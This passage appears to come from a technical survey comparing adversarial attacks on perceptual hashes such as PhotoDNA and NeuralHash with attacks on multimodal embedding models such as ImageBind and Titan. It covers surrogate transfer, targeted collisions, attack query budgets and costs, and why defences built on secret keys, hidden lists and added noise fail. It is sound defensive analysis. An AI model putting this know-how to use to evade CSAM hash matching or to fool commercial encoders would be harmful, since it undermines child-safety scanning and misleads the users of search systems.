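If the alteration reaches a cosine of 0.96 on the surrogate, the first distance on the right is 0.28. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance on the real encoder is at most 0.48, so the cosine is at least 0.88 and the attack should work. The bound is too loose to guarantee this when $\eta = 0.6$.

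An attack built on a surrogate transfers only if the surrogate and its target agree on the altered picture as well as on ordinary ones. A network that learns to imitate a hash from ordinary photos may match it on those photos and still respond quite differently to an adversarial change. Prokos and colleagues attribute their failure to a surrogate that fitted the hash poorly, which they found unsurprising for such irregular functions. A surrogate that starts from the same trained weights as its target has a large advantage, because much of its response to unusual changes comes from those weights. The hash experiments used a network trained to imitate the target, while the embedding experiments used a downloaded model related to it, so the results don't show that embeddings are generally easier to attack through surrogates than hashes.

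In the bottom row of the table, only the results for ImageBind and AudioCLIP measure transfer, because the other two targets are the surrogates themselves. Both encoders already had a relative among the surrogates, and alterations made on that relative alone had success rates of 100 per cent on ImageBind and 88 per cent on AudioCLIP. Making the alteration on both surrogates together produced one picture that worked on both families, which is a real gain for an attacker who doesn't know which family a system belongs to. This result does not show that the attack could reach an encoder with no relative among the surrogates.

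Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had found much the same pattern among hashes three years earlier. They also found that attacks succeeded less often between different network designs, even when the networks were trained on the same images. A reader who knew both hashing papers could have predicted the table's results fairly well, but would also have needed to know that many embedding systems, unlike PhotoDNA and PDQ, descend from a few public models, so an attacker can often download a suitable related model for free.

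The evidence on encoders of unknown ancestry is mixed. Zhang and colleagues prepared 50 photos on public encoders and tested them on Amazon's Titan. About 3 per cent worked without further queries, which is only one or two photos. They suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that their hybrid method may work beyond related encoders. Three years later, Nie and colleagues attacked commercial chatbots using public CLIP models as surrogates and succeeded with 77 per cent of photos, though by a fairly generous measure. The rise could be due partly to shared ancestry and partly to better attack methods, but nobody outside the companies can separate the two.

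### Findings with no counterpart in perceptual hashing

An exact copy of a stored picture has a digest distance of zero, which an attacker can equal with an exact collision but can't beat. In a shared embedding space, an altered photo can score higher than the genuine match, because a photo's genuine partner is usually something like its caption, with a similarity well below the maximum. With white-box access to ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues produced altered photos with a mean cosine of 0.96 (standard deviation 0.02), compared with 0.29 (standard deviation 0.05) for genuine pairs, so the two groups hardly overlap.

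An adversarial input can score higher than a genuine match only when the system counts something other than an exact copy as genuine, such as a caption, a sound or another picture of the same kind of thing. If the system uses embeddings only to find copies of a picture, an exact copy has a cosine of 1, so the attacker can again do no better than tie. Outscoring a genuine match also requires good access to the model, and the attacks on Titan did not achieve it.

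Attackers also have a wider choice of targets in a shared embedding space, because they can target a sentence even if no suitable picture exists. PhotoDNA can compare a picture only with other pictures, so an attacker needs a digest that some picture has produced.

The third difference, the range of later uses, has a partial precedent. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer made pictures collide partway through a hash, using the same reasoning that lets an attacker ignore the later task in an embedding system. In hashing, however, every later step was still a way to produce a digest, so the papers gave no reason to consider a program that would describe the picture aloud or draw a new one.

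### Adversarial examples as the common ancestor

Hashing and embedding attacks could resemble each other because both come from the same earlier research. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that faint changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Two years later, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, changed the goal from a wrong label to a chosen internal representation. They took a source picture $x$ and an unrelated target picture $t$, and solved

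$$\min_{x'} \lVert \varphi(x')-\varphi(t)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \delta ,$$

where $\varphi$ gives the values at some layer of the network and $\delta$ is the largest change to any colour value, usually 10 of the 256 brightness levels. Replace the squared distance with a cosine, and let the target be a sentence, and this is essentially the white-box attack on ImageBind.

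Sabour and colleagues also obtained early versions of several later results. On their main network, 95 of 100 altered pictures were classified as the target's class, and on the others 97 to 100 per cent were, although the attack never used class labels. The altered picture usually lay much closer to the target than other pictures of the target's class lay to their own nearest neighbours. Depending on the network, it had the same three nearest neighbours as the target in 71 to 91 per cent of cases. This research on classifiers was therefore a precedent, eight years before ImageBind, for altered inputs that lie closer to a target than its genuine partner does.

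They even ran a simple counterpart to the later tests with image generators. Using a method that reconstructs a picture from a network's internal values, they found that reconstructions from the upper layers resembled the target, while those from lower layers kept more of the source. In *Robust Cross-Modal Retrieval by Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Sun and Zhao (2022) noted more broadly, for systems that search across media, that attacking the representation can make it simple to attack the tasks that depend on it.

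The 2015 study would not have led to a better forecast about surrogates. On average, the other networks also misclassified 54 per cent of pictures altered using one network, but usually not as the target. This again fits the rule that a chosen target transfers only between closely related models. The method of making one alteration using several models at once came later, and Zhang and colleagues took it from a 2017 paper on adversarial examples.

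The methods sections support the idea that the hashing and embedding attacks have a common origin. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer adapted the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues, and so did Sabour and colleagues. Struppek and colleagues name adversarial attacks as the work most similar to their own attacks on NeuralHash. Zhang and colleagues describe their technique as standard and cite no paper on perceptual hashing. The only collision study they discuss concerns text models. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, but there is no sign that the embedding attacks depended on the hashing ones.

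Prokos and colleagues argue that, before their work, it was unclear whether methods from machine learning would succeed on hashes that don't use neural networks. Their results, and the shallow-hash collisions of 2020, showed that the weakness extends beyond neural networks, which research on classifiers could not have shown. This is important for anyone running PhotoDNA or PDQ, but it was of little help in forecasting attacks on ImageBind, which is a neural network.

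### Hashes that cover pictures and text

Deep cross-modal hashing offers a further test because it lies between the two fields. It trains one neural network for pictures and another for text to give related items similar short codes, so a search for text by picture only has to count differing bits. The codes are digests that also form a shared space. If the embedding attacks had come from perceptual hashing, the ideas should have crossed over here.

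The first exact targeted collisions in perceptual hashes came a year after an attack on cross-modal retrieval. In 2019, in *Cross-Modal Learning with Adversarial Samples*, Li, Deng and colleagues used white-box access to attack two systems that search across pictures and text. They aimed to make a picture or text query return irrelevant results in the other medium. They presented their work as the first to show adversarial examples across media, and they too built on Szegedy and colleagues.

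They measured search quality by mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one. With 32-bit codes on the larger of two datasets, the newer system's score fell from 0.660 to 0.460 for picture queries and from 0.677 to 0.351 for text queries. On the smaller dataset, it fell from 0.805 to 0.665 for picture queries and from 0.805 to 0.589 for text queries. These drops probably understate the damage, because two items counted as relevant to each other if they shared any label, and even a random order would therefore score well above zero.

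The text results are less realistic than the picture results. The systems represented a text as a list of word counts, and the attack made small changes directly to those counts. The changed counts may not match any real sentence, so an attacker who could only type a query might not be able to produce them.

Li and colleagues also wanted the altered query to behave normally within its own medium, because an operator could otherwise catch it by running a picture-to-picture search and noticing poor results. With this added aim, picture-to-picture search on the smaller dataset scored 0.674, compared with 0.420 without it, but the attack did somewhat less damage across media. The embedding attacks on ImageBind had no such aim and moved the whole vector to the target.

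Two years later, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) used a query attack to fool these systems without access to the networks, in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Cross-Modal Hamming Retrieval*. They report that their method needed fewer interactions with the target and performed about as well as the best earlier attacks. By 2021, researchers had shown both white-box and query attacks on a space shared by pictures and text.

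The 2019 attack still did not let an attacker choose the target. It only pushed results away from the right answer. In *Targeted Adversarial Attack Against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) described a version that returns results of the attacker's choice, but they published it in October 2023, too late to count as a forecast. They also noted that few studies had looked at attacks on these systems.

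Targeted attacks on deep hashes for pictures alone were further along, and one of them anticipated the hubs. In 2020 *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* described how to make a picture's code resemble those of a whole set of pictures with a chosen label. The method first finds a representative code by letting the set vote on each bit. If the codes are $b_1,\dots,b_n$, with each bit written as −1 or 1, then bit $j$ of the representative is

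$$a_j = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_{ij}\Big).$$

Taking the majority value of each bit minimises the total Hamming distance to the set, because the total is a sum over separate bits and the majority value causes the fewest disagreements on each. The hubs of 2024 rely on the mean of many query embeddings, which is the same construction without the rounding to −1 or 1. The majority code therefore anticipated a specific embedding attack more closely than anything in the work on PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash. However, *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* reported in March 2023 that researchers still had no reliable and efficient attack for benchmarking defences.

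Since then, ideas have also moved from multimedia models back to hashing. *DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attacks deep hashes by using a language model's description of the target picture to guide changes to the source picture. A further network links pictures and text to the binary codes.

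## Keeping the algorithm, the database or a key secret

An operator can try to hide four things from an attacker: the algorithm, the list of targets, a key that changes how the function works, and random noise added at each comparison. Security engineers usually distrust a secret algorithm, because attackers can often work it out from its use and output. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Pursuit's *Facebook, the government and revenge porn* accuses Facebook's then security chief of ignoring this principle when he explained why the company hashed images on its own servers instead of on users' phones. PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash have no key, so anyone who obtains the algorithm can compute the digest of any picture.

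### Hiding the algorithm

PhotoDNA is the best test case, because its owners have tried to keep it secret since 2009. Microsoft donated the rights to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives providers' reports of CSAM, and licensees sign non-disclosure agreements. Neither organisation has explained the secrecy, but Prokos and colleagues assume they worry that public analysis would make scanning less effective.

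The PhotoDNA algorithm was hard to keep secret because so many people needed a copy. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a 2023 European Commission report that more than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA. Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* describes its use in police software, from free forensic tools to platforms that serve whole countries. Any such program that computes digests on the customer's machine contains a working copy of the function. In 2020 someone extracted a copy from forensic software, and in 2021 a blog post gave a purported description of the algorithm. Deryck and colleagues published their mathematical description in March 2026.

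Customers of Microsoft's PhotoDNA cloud service send their images to Microsoft's servers, so they don't need a copy of the software. The *PhotoDNA Cloud Service Terms of Use* (2018) restrict the service to fighting child sexual abuse material and let Microsoft vet customers, audit their use and throttle their requests. An attacker can avoid these controls by running a leaked copy, as long as it computes the same digests as the cloud service.

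Secrecy considerably delayed published attacks on PhotoDNA. Eleven years passed before a copy of the program became public, and about seventeen before a mathematical description did. The description seems to have mattered even after the leak, because attacks took hours before it was published and seconds or minutes afterwards. The newer attacks also used different methods, so the description may not account for the whole improvement. Someone may also have attacked PhotoDNA earlier without publishing, since a person who extracted a copy privately had no reason to announce it.

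Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the owners' claims. In its report, the Commission repeats an estimate of at most one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report in which Hany Farid, PhotoDNA's co-creator, does not explain how he arrived at it. Microsoft states in its FAQ that nobody can reverse engineer the digests, but Deryck and colleagues recovered the rough shapes of pictures from them.

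In its security review of the NeuralHash system, Apple (2021) explained that outside researchers were supposed to inspect the code on the phone and confirm that it compared photos only with the official list. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* points out that keeping the algorithm secret would have undercut this promise.

Changing a function on users' devices helps only until someone extracts the new one. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* that Apple has updated NeuralHash since the first extraction and has not published the new network. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel nevertheless extracted a working network from an iPhone running firmware version 16.2.

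Another approach is to design a function that remains safe when everyone knows it. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, define two pictures as similar if, roughly, their pixel values differ by less than $t$ in total. A system can check this from the two digests alone. Even an attacker who knows the function cannot make it miss a similar pair, except with negligible probability.

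That guarantee covers evasion but not targeted collisions. Asghar and colleagues have evidence only that accidental false matches are rare and that deliberate ones may take a lot of computation to produce. The digests also get longer as the function tolerates more change, because a picture with $n$ values needs a digest of $t\log_2 n$ bits. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and takes up about 1.2 million bits. If the system hashed it in one piece, the digest would be shorter than the picture only if $t$ were below about 70,000, an average change of less than half a brightness step per value. Asghar and colleagues split such pictures into 1,000 blocks, which eases this limit. A slight crop would still change most of the pixel values, so the method can't yet replace PhotoDNA or PDQ.

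Hiding an encoder greatly weakens some attacks. Adversarial hubs and faintly altered document pages hardly worked when attackers had no access to the encoder or a closely related model. Labelling attacks succeeded less often on Amazon's closed Titan model than on open encoders.

However, hiding an encoder's weights protects it much less if attackers can download a closely related model, as attacks on commercial chatbots using public versions of CLIP suggest. An operator can test for this exposure by altering pictures to fool the public models attackers are most likely to use, then counting how many also fool its own encoder. A company that publishes a small model trained to imitate its closed one, as Google does with EmbeddingGemma 2 and Gemini Embedding 2, should test that pair first.

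### Hiding the list of targets

If the list is secret, an attacker has no digests to target. NCMEC gives its list to cloud storage providers in confidence, according to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*. It shares digests instead of pictures because technology companies may not legally store the pictures. Contracts and ordinary security can protect the list reasonably well on a provider's servers. Apple had a harder problem because it wanted phones to use a list that their owners couldn't read.

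Apple's solution was a form of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains the steps. In simplified form, let $y$ be a photo's NeuralHash digest, and let $P(y)$ be the point on an elliptic curve that a cryptographic hash assigns to it. Apple chooses a secret number $\alpha$ and a public point $g$. It sends every phone the point $\alpha g$ and a table of $\alpha P(y)$ for each digest on the list.

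For each photo, the phone looks up the corresponding table entry $T$, chooses random numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and computes

$$Q=\beta P(y)+\gamma g,\qquad S=\beta T+\gamma(\alpha g).$$

If the digest is on the list, $T=\alpha P(y)$, so $S=\alpha Q$. The phone uses $S$ to make an encryption key and sends Apple $Q$ with the encrypted data. Apple can multiply $Q$ by $\alpha$ to recover $S$ and decrypt the data. If the digest is not on the list, $S$ looks random to Apple, so Apple cannot decrypt the data.

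The phone does not have $\alpha$, so it can't distinguish a real entry for its photo from an unrelated one. Even someone who tampers with the phone learns only the size of the list, so an attacker can't use a phone to test whether an altered picture matches. A further layer of encryption kept Apple from reading any matches until an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 pictures.

The protocol hides the list but not NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork notes that anyone who has a picture on the list can compute its digest with the extracted function, and predicts that at least some digests would leak this way. Possessing such pictures is illegal, which reduces the number of possible attackers, but people who already trade in them may have many.

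Such an attacker would still not know which of the pictures were on the list. Apple planned to include only digests that at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied, and its table had room for only part of the full database. An attack would still be possible, but it would take more altered pictures. If a share $s$ of the attacker's candidate digests were on the list, reaching a given number of matches would take about $1/s$ times as many, or four times as many if a quarter were on it.

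The list also needs to stay confidential to protect the people in the pictures. Madden and colleagues reconstructed recognisable images from digests when the pictures were all of a similar kind, such as faces, though not well enough to identify the people. They recovered nothing meaningful from more varied photos. Deryck and colleagues later recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA digests, which strengthens the case for confidentiality even if an attacker can find targets elsewhere.

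A secret list helps much less in a shared embedding space, where any sentence can be the target. An attacker can aim at the general meaning of a hidden example without knowing the example itself. Suppose the attacker's sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with a hidden example, and the altered picture has a cosine of 0.96 with the sentence. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so the cosine between the picture and the hidden example is at least

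$$0.8\times0.96-0.6\times0.28=0.6.$$

That is about twice the average cosine between a real photo and its label on ImageBind. A hash attacker can't guess a target in this way, because knowing that a list contains a certain kind of picture reveals almost nothing about the picture's digest.

Hubs work best when the attacker has a sample of typical queries, so keeping a search system's query logs private should reduce the reach of hubs in a specialised collection. It does little to protect a general picture search, where typical queries are easy to guess.

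### Adding a secret key

An attacker who knows the whole algorithm of a keyed hash can still be unable to compute a digest without the key. Swaminathan, Mao and Wu (2006), in *Robust and secure image hashing*, built a randomised hash from the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. *A Secure and Robust Image Hashing Scheme Using Gaussian Pyramids* (2019) describes two steps where a key can be used, extracting features from the picture and turning them into a digest. Researchers developed such hashes largely for authentication and watermarking, where one organisation can both create and check the digests.

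A key becomes less secure as an attacker sees more digests made with it. If the key contains $k$ bits of uncertainty and each known pair of a picture and its digest reveals $r$ of them, about $k/r$ pairs are enough to determine it. For a 128-bit key that leaks four bits per pair, that is 32 pairs. This number is a version of Claude Shannon's "unicity distance", which *Unicity Distance of Robust Image Hashing* applied to two schemes that were new at the time. In both, an attacker could accurately estimate the key, or something equivalent to it, after several dozen uses.

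The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the digests, so it doesn't necessarily rule out a keyed hash for a service that hashes billions of pictures. The hash can last much longer on a server that returns only a decision, or nothing at all. If it runs on a phone, people could extract the key along with the algorithm.

A private key also makes it harder for platforms to share digests. If each platform uses its own key, they can't exchange digests directly, because a digest made with one key can't be matched against digests made with another. A curator such as NCMEC has the original pictures and could compute a separate list for each platform, but it would have to run every platform's keyed function and repeat the work whenever a key changed. If all the platforms share one key, more than 150 organisations have to protect the same secret, which is roughly the arrangement that failed for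 PhotoDNA.

Young and colleagues recommend unique keys as one possible safeguard before a company opens its watermark detector to the public. Keys suit watermarking better than they suit perceptual hashing, because a company can recognise media it has marked itself without anyone else's list of hashes.

The key must also take effect early enough in the computation. Suppose an altered picture $x'$ has exactly the same digest as the target $t$, and the operator then applies some keyed function $F_K$ to every digest. For every possible key,

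$$H(x')=H(t)\;\Rightarrow\; F_K(H(x'))=F_K(H(t)).$$

The collision survives because the two pictures already had the same perceptual digest before the key was used. Educated Guesswork gives the example of applying SHA-1, a cryptographic hash, to a perceptual digest, which changes every digest but removes no collisions. Apple's secret number $\alpha$ has the same limitation, since the protocol uses it only after NeuralHash has computed the digest.

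The same mistake is possible with embeddings. An operator might take a public encoder and rotate all its vectors with a secret matrix $R$, hoping that attackers will no longer know where the targets are. A rotation satisfies $R^\top R=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and leaves every length unchanged. For any two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(Ru,Rv)=\frac{u^\top R^\top R\,v}{\lVert Ru\rVert\,\lVert Rv\rVert}=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\cos(u,v).$$

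If an attacker has aligned a picture with a sentence on the public encoder, the two are therefore just as close after the rotation. The search results and labels also stay the same, which is why the rotation doesn't reduce accuracy. A transformation that does change the cosines can disturb both genuine and adversarial matches, but it can't separate two inputs that already have the same vector.

A secret rotation might at least make a stolen collection of vectors harder to read, but this protection is also weak. An attacker who knows both the original and rotated versions of enough vectors can solve for $R$ with ordinary linear algebra. Knowing both versions of 768 linearly independent vectors would be enough for EmbeddingGemma 2.

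An attacker can sometimes manage without known pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a translator that converts text embeddings from an unknown model's space into a known one. They needed neither matching examples nor access to the unknown model. They could infer sensitive information about the original documents from the translated vectors, so keeping the model's identity secret is poor protection for a stolen database. Their work is less of a threat for adversarial alignment, because translating a vector gives an attacker an approximate position in another space but doesn't reveal how a hidden image encoder responds to changes in a picture.

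The key can interfere with adversarial alignment only if it affects the encoder or the picture before the encoder processes it. AprilPyone and Kiya tested this for image classifiers in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2021). They scrambled small blocks of each picture according to a secret key and trained the classifier on the scrambled pictures. Attackers who lacked the key hardly reduced the classifier's accuracy, even when they knew the method.

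This is promising, but a classifier with a fixed set of labels is much simpler than a shared embedding space. Each new key requires further training, which is expensive for a large encoder, and the operator would then have to embed the whole collection again. A customer who rents an encoder through an API can't retrain it at all. Query attacks also remain possible, because the attacker can submit ordinary pictures and let the operator's system apply the key.

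### Adding noise at each comparison

Madden and colleagues proposed randomly flipping some of a digest's bits, so that an attacker who submits pictures gets unreliable feedback. They tested flipping 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the bits against attacks meant to stop a known picture from matching. On PhotoDNA, when an attack had to change more than 30 per cent of the digest, the defence cut the strongest attack's success rate from 92 to 27 per cent. When the attack had to change only 10 or 20 per cent, 98 to 100 per cent of attempts still succeeded. Flipping more bits made almost no difference.

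The researchers did not test the defence on targeted collisions. In their experiments, which limited the number of queries and the visible damage, targeted attacks failed at every threshold up to 30 per cent even without the defence. They also considered only black-box attackers, reasoning that the functions were proprietary. That assumption no longer holds for PhotoDNA.

Nor did they measure how many genuine matches the noise would cost, but simple arithmetic gives an idea. If two digests differ in a fraction $d$ of their bits, and the system flips each bit of one digest with probability $q$, the expected difference becomes

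$$d' = q+(1-2q)\,d .$$

With $q=0.1$, an exact copy of a picture would differ from its stored PDQ digest in about 26 of 256 bits, against PDQ's recommended limit of 31. A recompressed copy that originally differed in 10 bits would differ in about 34 and usually fail to match. A system that required identical NeuralHash digests would miss almost every copy.

The operator could raise the matching threshold to compensate, but the noise would then mainly blur the boundary between a match and a non-match, by about five bits either way on PDQ. If the system returns the digest and adds fresh noise each time, an attacker could also submit the same picture nine times and take the majority value of each bit, which would recover the entire noise-free PDQ digest about four times in five. Deriving the noise from the picture and a secret key would stop this, but the defence would then depend on the key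 staying secret.

Noise has a more basic weakness against an attacker who has the hash function. That attacker can make an exact collision without querying the operator's system. The altered picture then has the same digest as a genuine copy before the system adds noise, so both are equally likely to match afterwards, however much noise is used.

In a shared embedding space, adding noise to the finished vector can hurt genuine matches more than adversarial ones. If the system adds random noise with the same norm as the vector, and the space has hundreds of dimensions, the noise is nearly at right angles to any given target and divides each cosine by about $\sqrt2$. On ImageBind, an adversarial match would fall from 0.96 to about 0.68 and an average genuine match from 0.29 to about 0.21, so the genuine match would drop below a fixed cut-off first.

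### Which secrets to rely on

| Secret | Perceptual hashes | Shared embedding spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A useful delay if it stays on a server; none to count on if it runs on users' devices | Substantial help if attackers have no close public relative; much less otherwise |
| List of targets | Makes false matches harder to produce and protects the people in the pictures | Little help, because the attacker can choose a target; private query logs help somewhat |
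| Key applied before or inside the function | Strong in principle on a server that reveals no digests, but makes sharing difficult | Promising for classifiers; unproven for shared spaces |
| Key applied to the finished output | No help against exact collisions | A rotation gives no help against adversarial alignment |
| Fresh noise at each comparison | Weak, with a cost in missed matches | Weak if added to the finished vector |

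An operator that relies on a secret should also know how quickly it could replace that secret. Educated Guesswork notes that if the second hash Apple planned to run on its servers had leaked, Apple could have changed it without updating any phones, although the child safety organisations would have had to recompute their lists. Replacing a leaked encoder would mean embedding the whole collection again. PhotoDNA is still in use six years after its first public leak. Replacing it would require new digests from the curators and new software at more than 150 organisations.

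## Limiting and watching queries

An operator can cap how many pictures each customer submits, charge for each one, and look for suspicious runs of submissions. All of this works only against attackers who have to use the service. Three questions, asked in this order, show how much a limit is worth:

1. Can an attacker run a copy of the hash function or encoder? If so, a limit does nothing to stop the attacker from making an altered picture.
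2. If not, is a closely related model public? If so, the attacker can prepare the picture on that model and may need only one query, the upload itself.
3. If not, what does each reply contain? A numerical score tells the attacker whether the last change helped. A bare yes or no usually doesn't.

Attackers can avoid query limits on PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA by running PDQ's published code or an extracted copy of the other two. They can also run open encoders such as ImageBind themselves. A company can limit queries to its own search engine, but if the engine uses a commercial embedding model, an attacker can open a separate account with the vendor and query the same model there.

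### What a hash-matching service gives away

Microsoft tightly restricts access to PhotoDNA's cloud service. Microsoft says a third party assesses each application individually. The terms of use let Microsoft recheck eligibility or suspend access at any time. They also let it report to NCMEC how many of a named customer's pictures matched. Developers can test their software on a separate database of harmless pictures, so they have little reason to experiment on the real list.

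The service also reveals little in its replies. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Throttle requests to PhotoDNA API* (2023), a ticket by developers connecting Wikimedia's sites to the service, lists a reply's contents as whether the picture matched and which source supplied the matching entry, with no digest or distance. Someone who only posts pictures on a customer's website learns even less, and they may lose their account after the first match.

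Suppose that a service compared PDQ digests using the recommended limit of 31 bits and answered only yes or no. If the 256 bits behaved like independent coin tosses, the chance that a random picture matched a given entry would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{k=0}^{31}\binom{256}{k}\approx 2^{-123}.$$

Even with a million entries on the list, the chance of matching any of them would be about $2^{-103}$. An attacker would keep getting "no" as the answer, with no sign of which changes were helping.

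Real digests are less evenly distributed than random bits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several natural collisions in NeuralHash after hashing only $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) pictures of faces, whereas an ideal hash of that length would need about $2^{48}$. They were looking for any two pictures that matched, which is much easier than matching a given entry, but their result shows that calculations for an ideal hash can greatly overstate security. Yes-or-no replies also give less protection against evasion, where the attacker starts with a picture that already matches.

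Services differ in how much they return:

| Service | Reply when nothing matches | Reply when something matches |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA cloud service, as documented in 2023 | No match | Match, and the source of the entry |
| Hive's interface to Thorn's CSAM database | Empty list | Distance, and an identifier for the entry |
| Microsoft's matching against a customer's own image list | No score | Score from 0 to 1, the matched picture and its labels |
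| Commercial embedding model | Whole vector | Whole vector |

The second row comes from Hive's *CSAM Detection*, which describes an interface the company is replacing, and the third comes from Microsoft's *Learn image moderation concepts*. Both designs return a score only for pictures within the matching threshold, so the attacker gets no guidance from scores during the hardest part of the search. A score could still help refine a match afterwards.

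Researchers usually assume that an attacker learns more from each query than a yes or no. Prokos and colleagues ran copies of the hash functions on their own machines and could read the full digest. The black-box attacker in *Double Down on Defense*, which tests evasion, receives the Hamming distance for every query. These results overstate the danger to a service that answers only yes or no, if the attacker has no copy of the hash function.

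### How many queries a targeted collision needs

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier work had exaggerated the weakness of perceptual hashes by ignoring realistic limits. They allowed up to 5,000 queries per picture and only modest visible damage. An attack succeeded if the altered picture's digest differed from the target's in fewer than 10 per cent of its bits. None of the six attack methods they tried on 100 ImageNet pictures ever succeeded against PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash. With 100 pictures, the true success rate of any one method could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

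By Madden and colleagues' count, the earlier attacks by Prokos and colleagues took about 2 million queries per picture on PhotoDNA and 600,000 on PDQ, which is 400 and 120 times the later budget. Those attacks also altered the pictures about two and four times as much as the new limit allowed. The PDQ figure probably applies to the slowest runs, since Prokos and colleagues report that runs took from 600 to 6,000 rounds. At the same number of queries per round, the fastest would have needed about 60,000 queries.

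Madden and colleagues attribute part of the hashes' resistance to small, random-looking changes in the digest. The attacker makes trial changes of size $\beta$ and measures how each affects the distance to the target. If the distance also varies randomly by about $\sigma$, averaging $K$ independent trials leaves an error in the estimated slope of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\beta\sqrt{K}} .$$

Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many queries. Madden and colleagues suggest that $\sigma$ is about 100 times $\beta$. A single trial would then have an error of 100, and using all 5,000 queries on one estimate would reduce it to about 1.4, with none left for the next step. Larger trial changes also reduce the error but make the estimate cruder. On this account, a query limit slows an attack considerably without making it impossible.

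It is less clear that 5,000 queries is a realistic limit. Madden and colleagues explain that slow hashing programs restricted how many queries they could run, so the budget partly reflects their own equipment. PhotoDNA's cloud service allows five requests a second, or up to 10 million a month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. At that rate, 5,000 queries would take less than 17 minutes, 600,000 would take 33 hours and 2 million would take between four and five days. Such a limit manages server load but would hardly hinder an attacker who had an approved account and received digests. The vetting and the yes-or-no replies protect the service much more.

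Research published in 2026 weakens the finding in two ways. Krylov and colleagues reduced the number of queries an attack needs, although their combined scores don't show whether 5,000 queries are now enough. The mathematical description of PhotoDNA matters more, because an attacker who has it can make exact collisions without querying the service.

The 2024 result therefore still applies to a hash that nobody outside the company can run, but outsiders can now run all three hashes in the experiment. For PhotoDNA, restricting the cloud service mainly protects the list. An attacker with an offline copy can compute any picture's digest but can't tell whether that digest is on the list, and unlimited queries would make that easy to check.

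### What an embedding attack costs

Attacks on embeddings have needed far fewer queries than attacks on hashes. The table gives approximate totals per picture for the hash attacks and the averages that Zhang and colleagues report for the encoders. In every test the attacker could read the full digest or vector.

| Target | Queries per picture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (Prokos and colleagues) | about 2 million | Near-matches for most pairs |
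| PDQ (Prokos and colleagues) | up to about 600,000 | Near-matches for all pairs |
| All three hashes (Madden and colleagues) | up to 5,000 | No matches |
| AudioCLIP | 4,112 | Attacker's label for 100% |
| ImageBind | 18,942 | Attacker's label for 98% |
| ImageBind, without stopping early | 100,000 | Same, and 38% of generated pictures show the target |
| Titan | 20,919 | Attacker's label for 30% |
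| Titan, starting from public encoders | 18,019 | Attacker's label for 42% |

Part of the difference comes from the attacker's goal. An altered photo only has to be closer to the target label than to the other labels, while a hash match has to fall within a fixed distance of the target hash. More demanding uses of an embedding also take more queries to attack. On ImageBind, about 19,000 queries were enough to attack labelling but not image generation, so a limit between 19,000 and 100,000 might protect an image generator but not a labelling system.

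Zhang and colleagues quote a price of $0.00006 per image for Titan, so the average query-only attack cost

$$20{,}919 \times \$0.00006 \approx \$1.26 .$$

Starting from public encoders reduced this to $1.08. Both figures probably understate the cost of a successful attempt. The search could run for up to 100,000 queries, and 70 per cent of the query-only attempts failed. If every failed attempt had used all 100,000, the average across all attempts would have been at least 70,000 queries, so either the reported average leaves out the failures or the researchers stopped them early.

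If the average includes the failed attempts, each success cost about $4.20, or $2.60 with the head start. If it excludes them and they ran to the limit, each success cost about $15, or $9.40 with the head start. An attacker who needs only one misleading picture can easily afford any of these amounts.

Prices seem to have changed little since then. Future AGI's *Amazon Nova 2 Multimodal Embeddings v1.0*, checked in May 2026, lists Amazon's newer model at the same $0.00006 per image. CloudPrice's *amazon titan 1 embed image* lists Titan at $0.00003 in batch mode, consistent with the half-price batch processing that AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* advertises for selected models. Batch mode is of limited use for this attack because each new picture depends on the reply to an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues also quote $0.0025 per image for a Google embedding model. At that price, 20,919 queries would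 cost about $52, which might discourage someone who wants thousands of altered pictures but not someone who wants one.

### Why an embedding service has to return the vector

A hash-matching service can keep digests on its own servers and compare them there, because the customer only needs to know whether a picture matched. An embedding service, however, sells the vectors. AWS (2025) and Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* both describe customers storing vectors and comparing them with one another for search, recommendations and other uses. Most of these customers could not use the service if it withheld the vectors.

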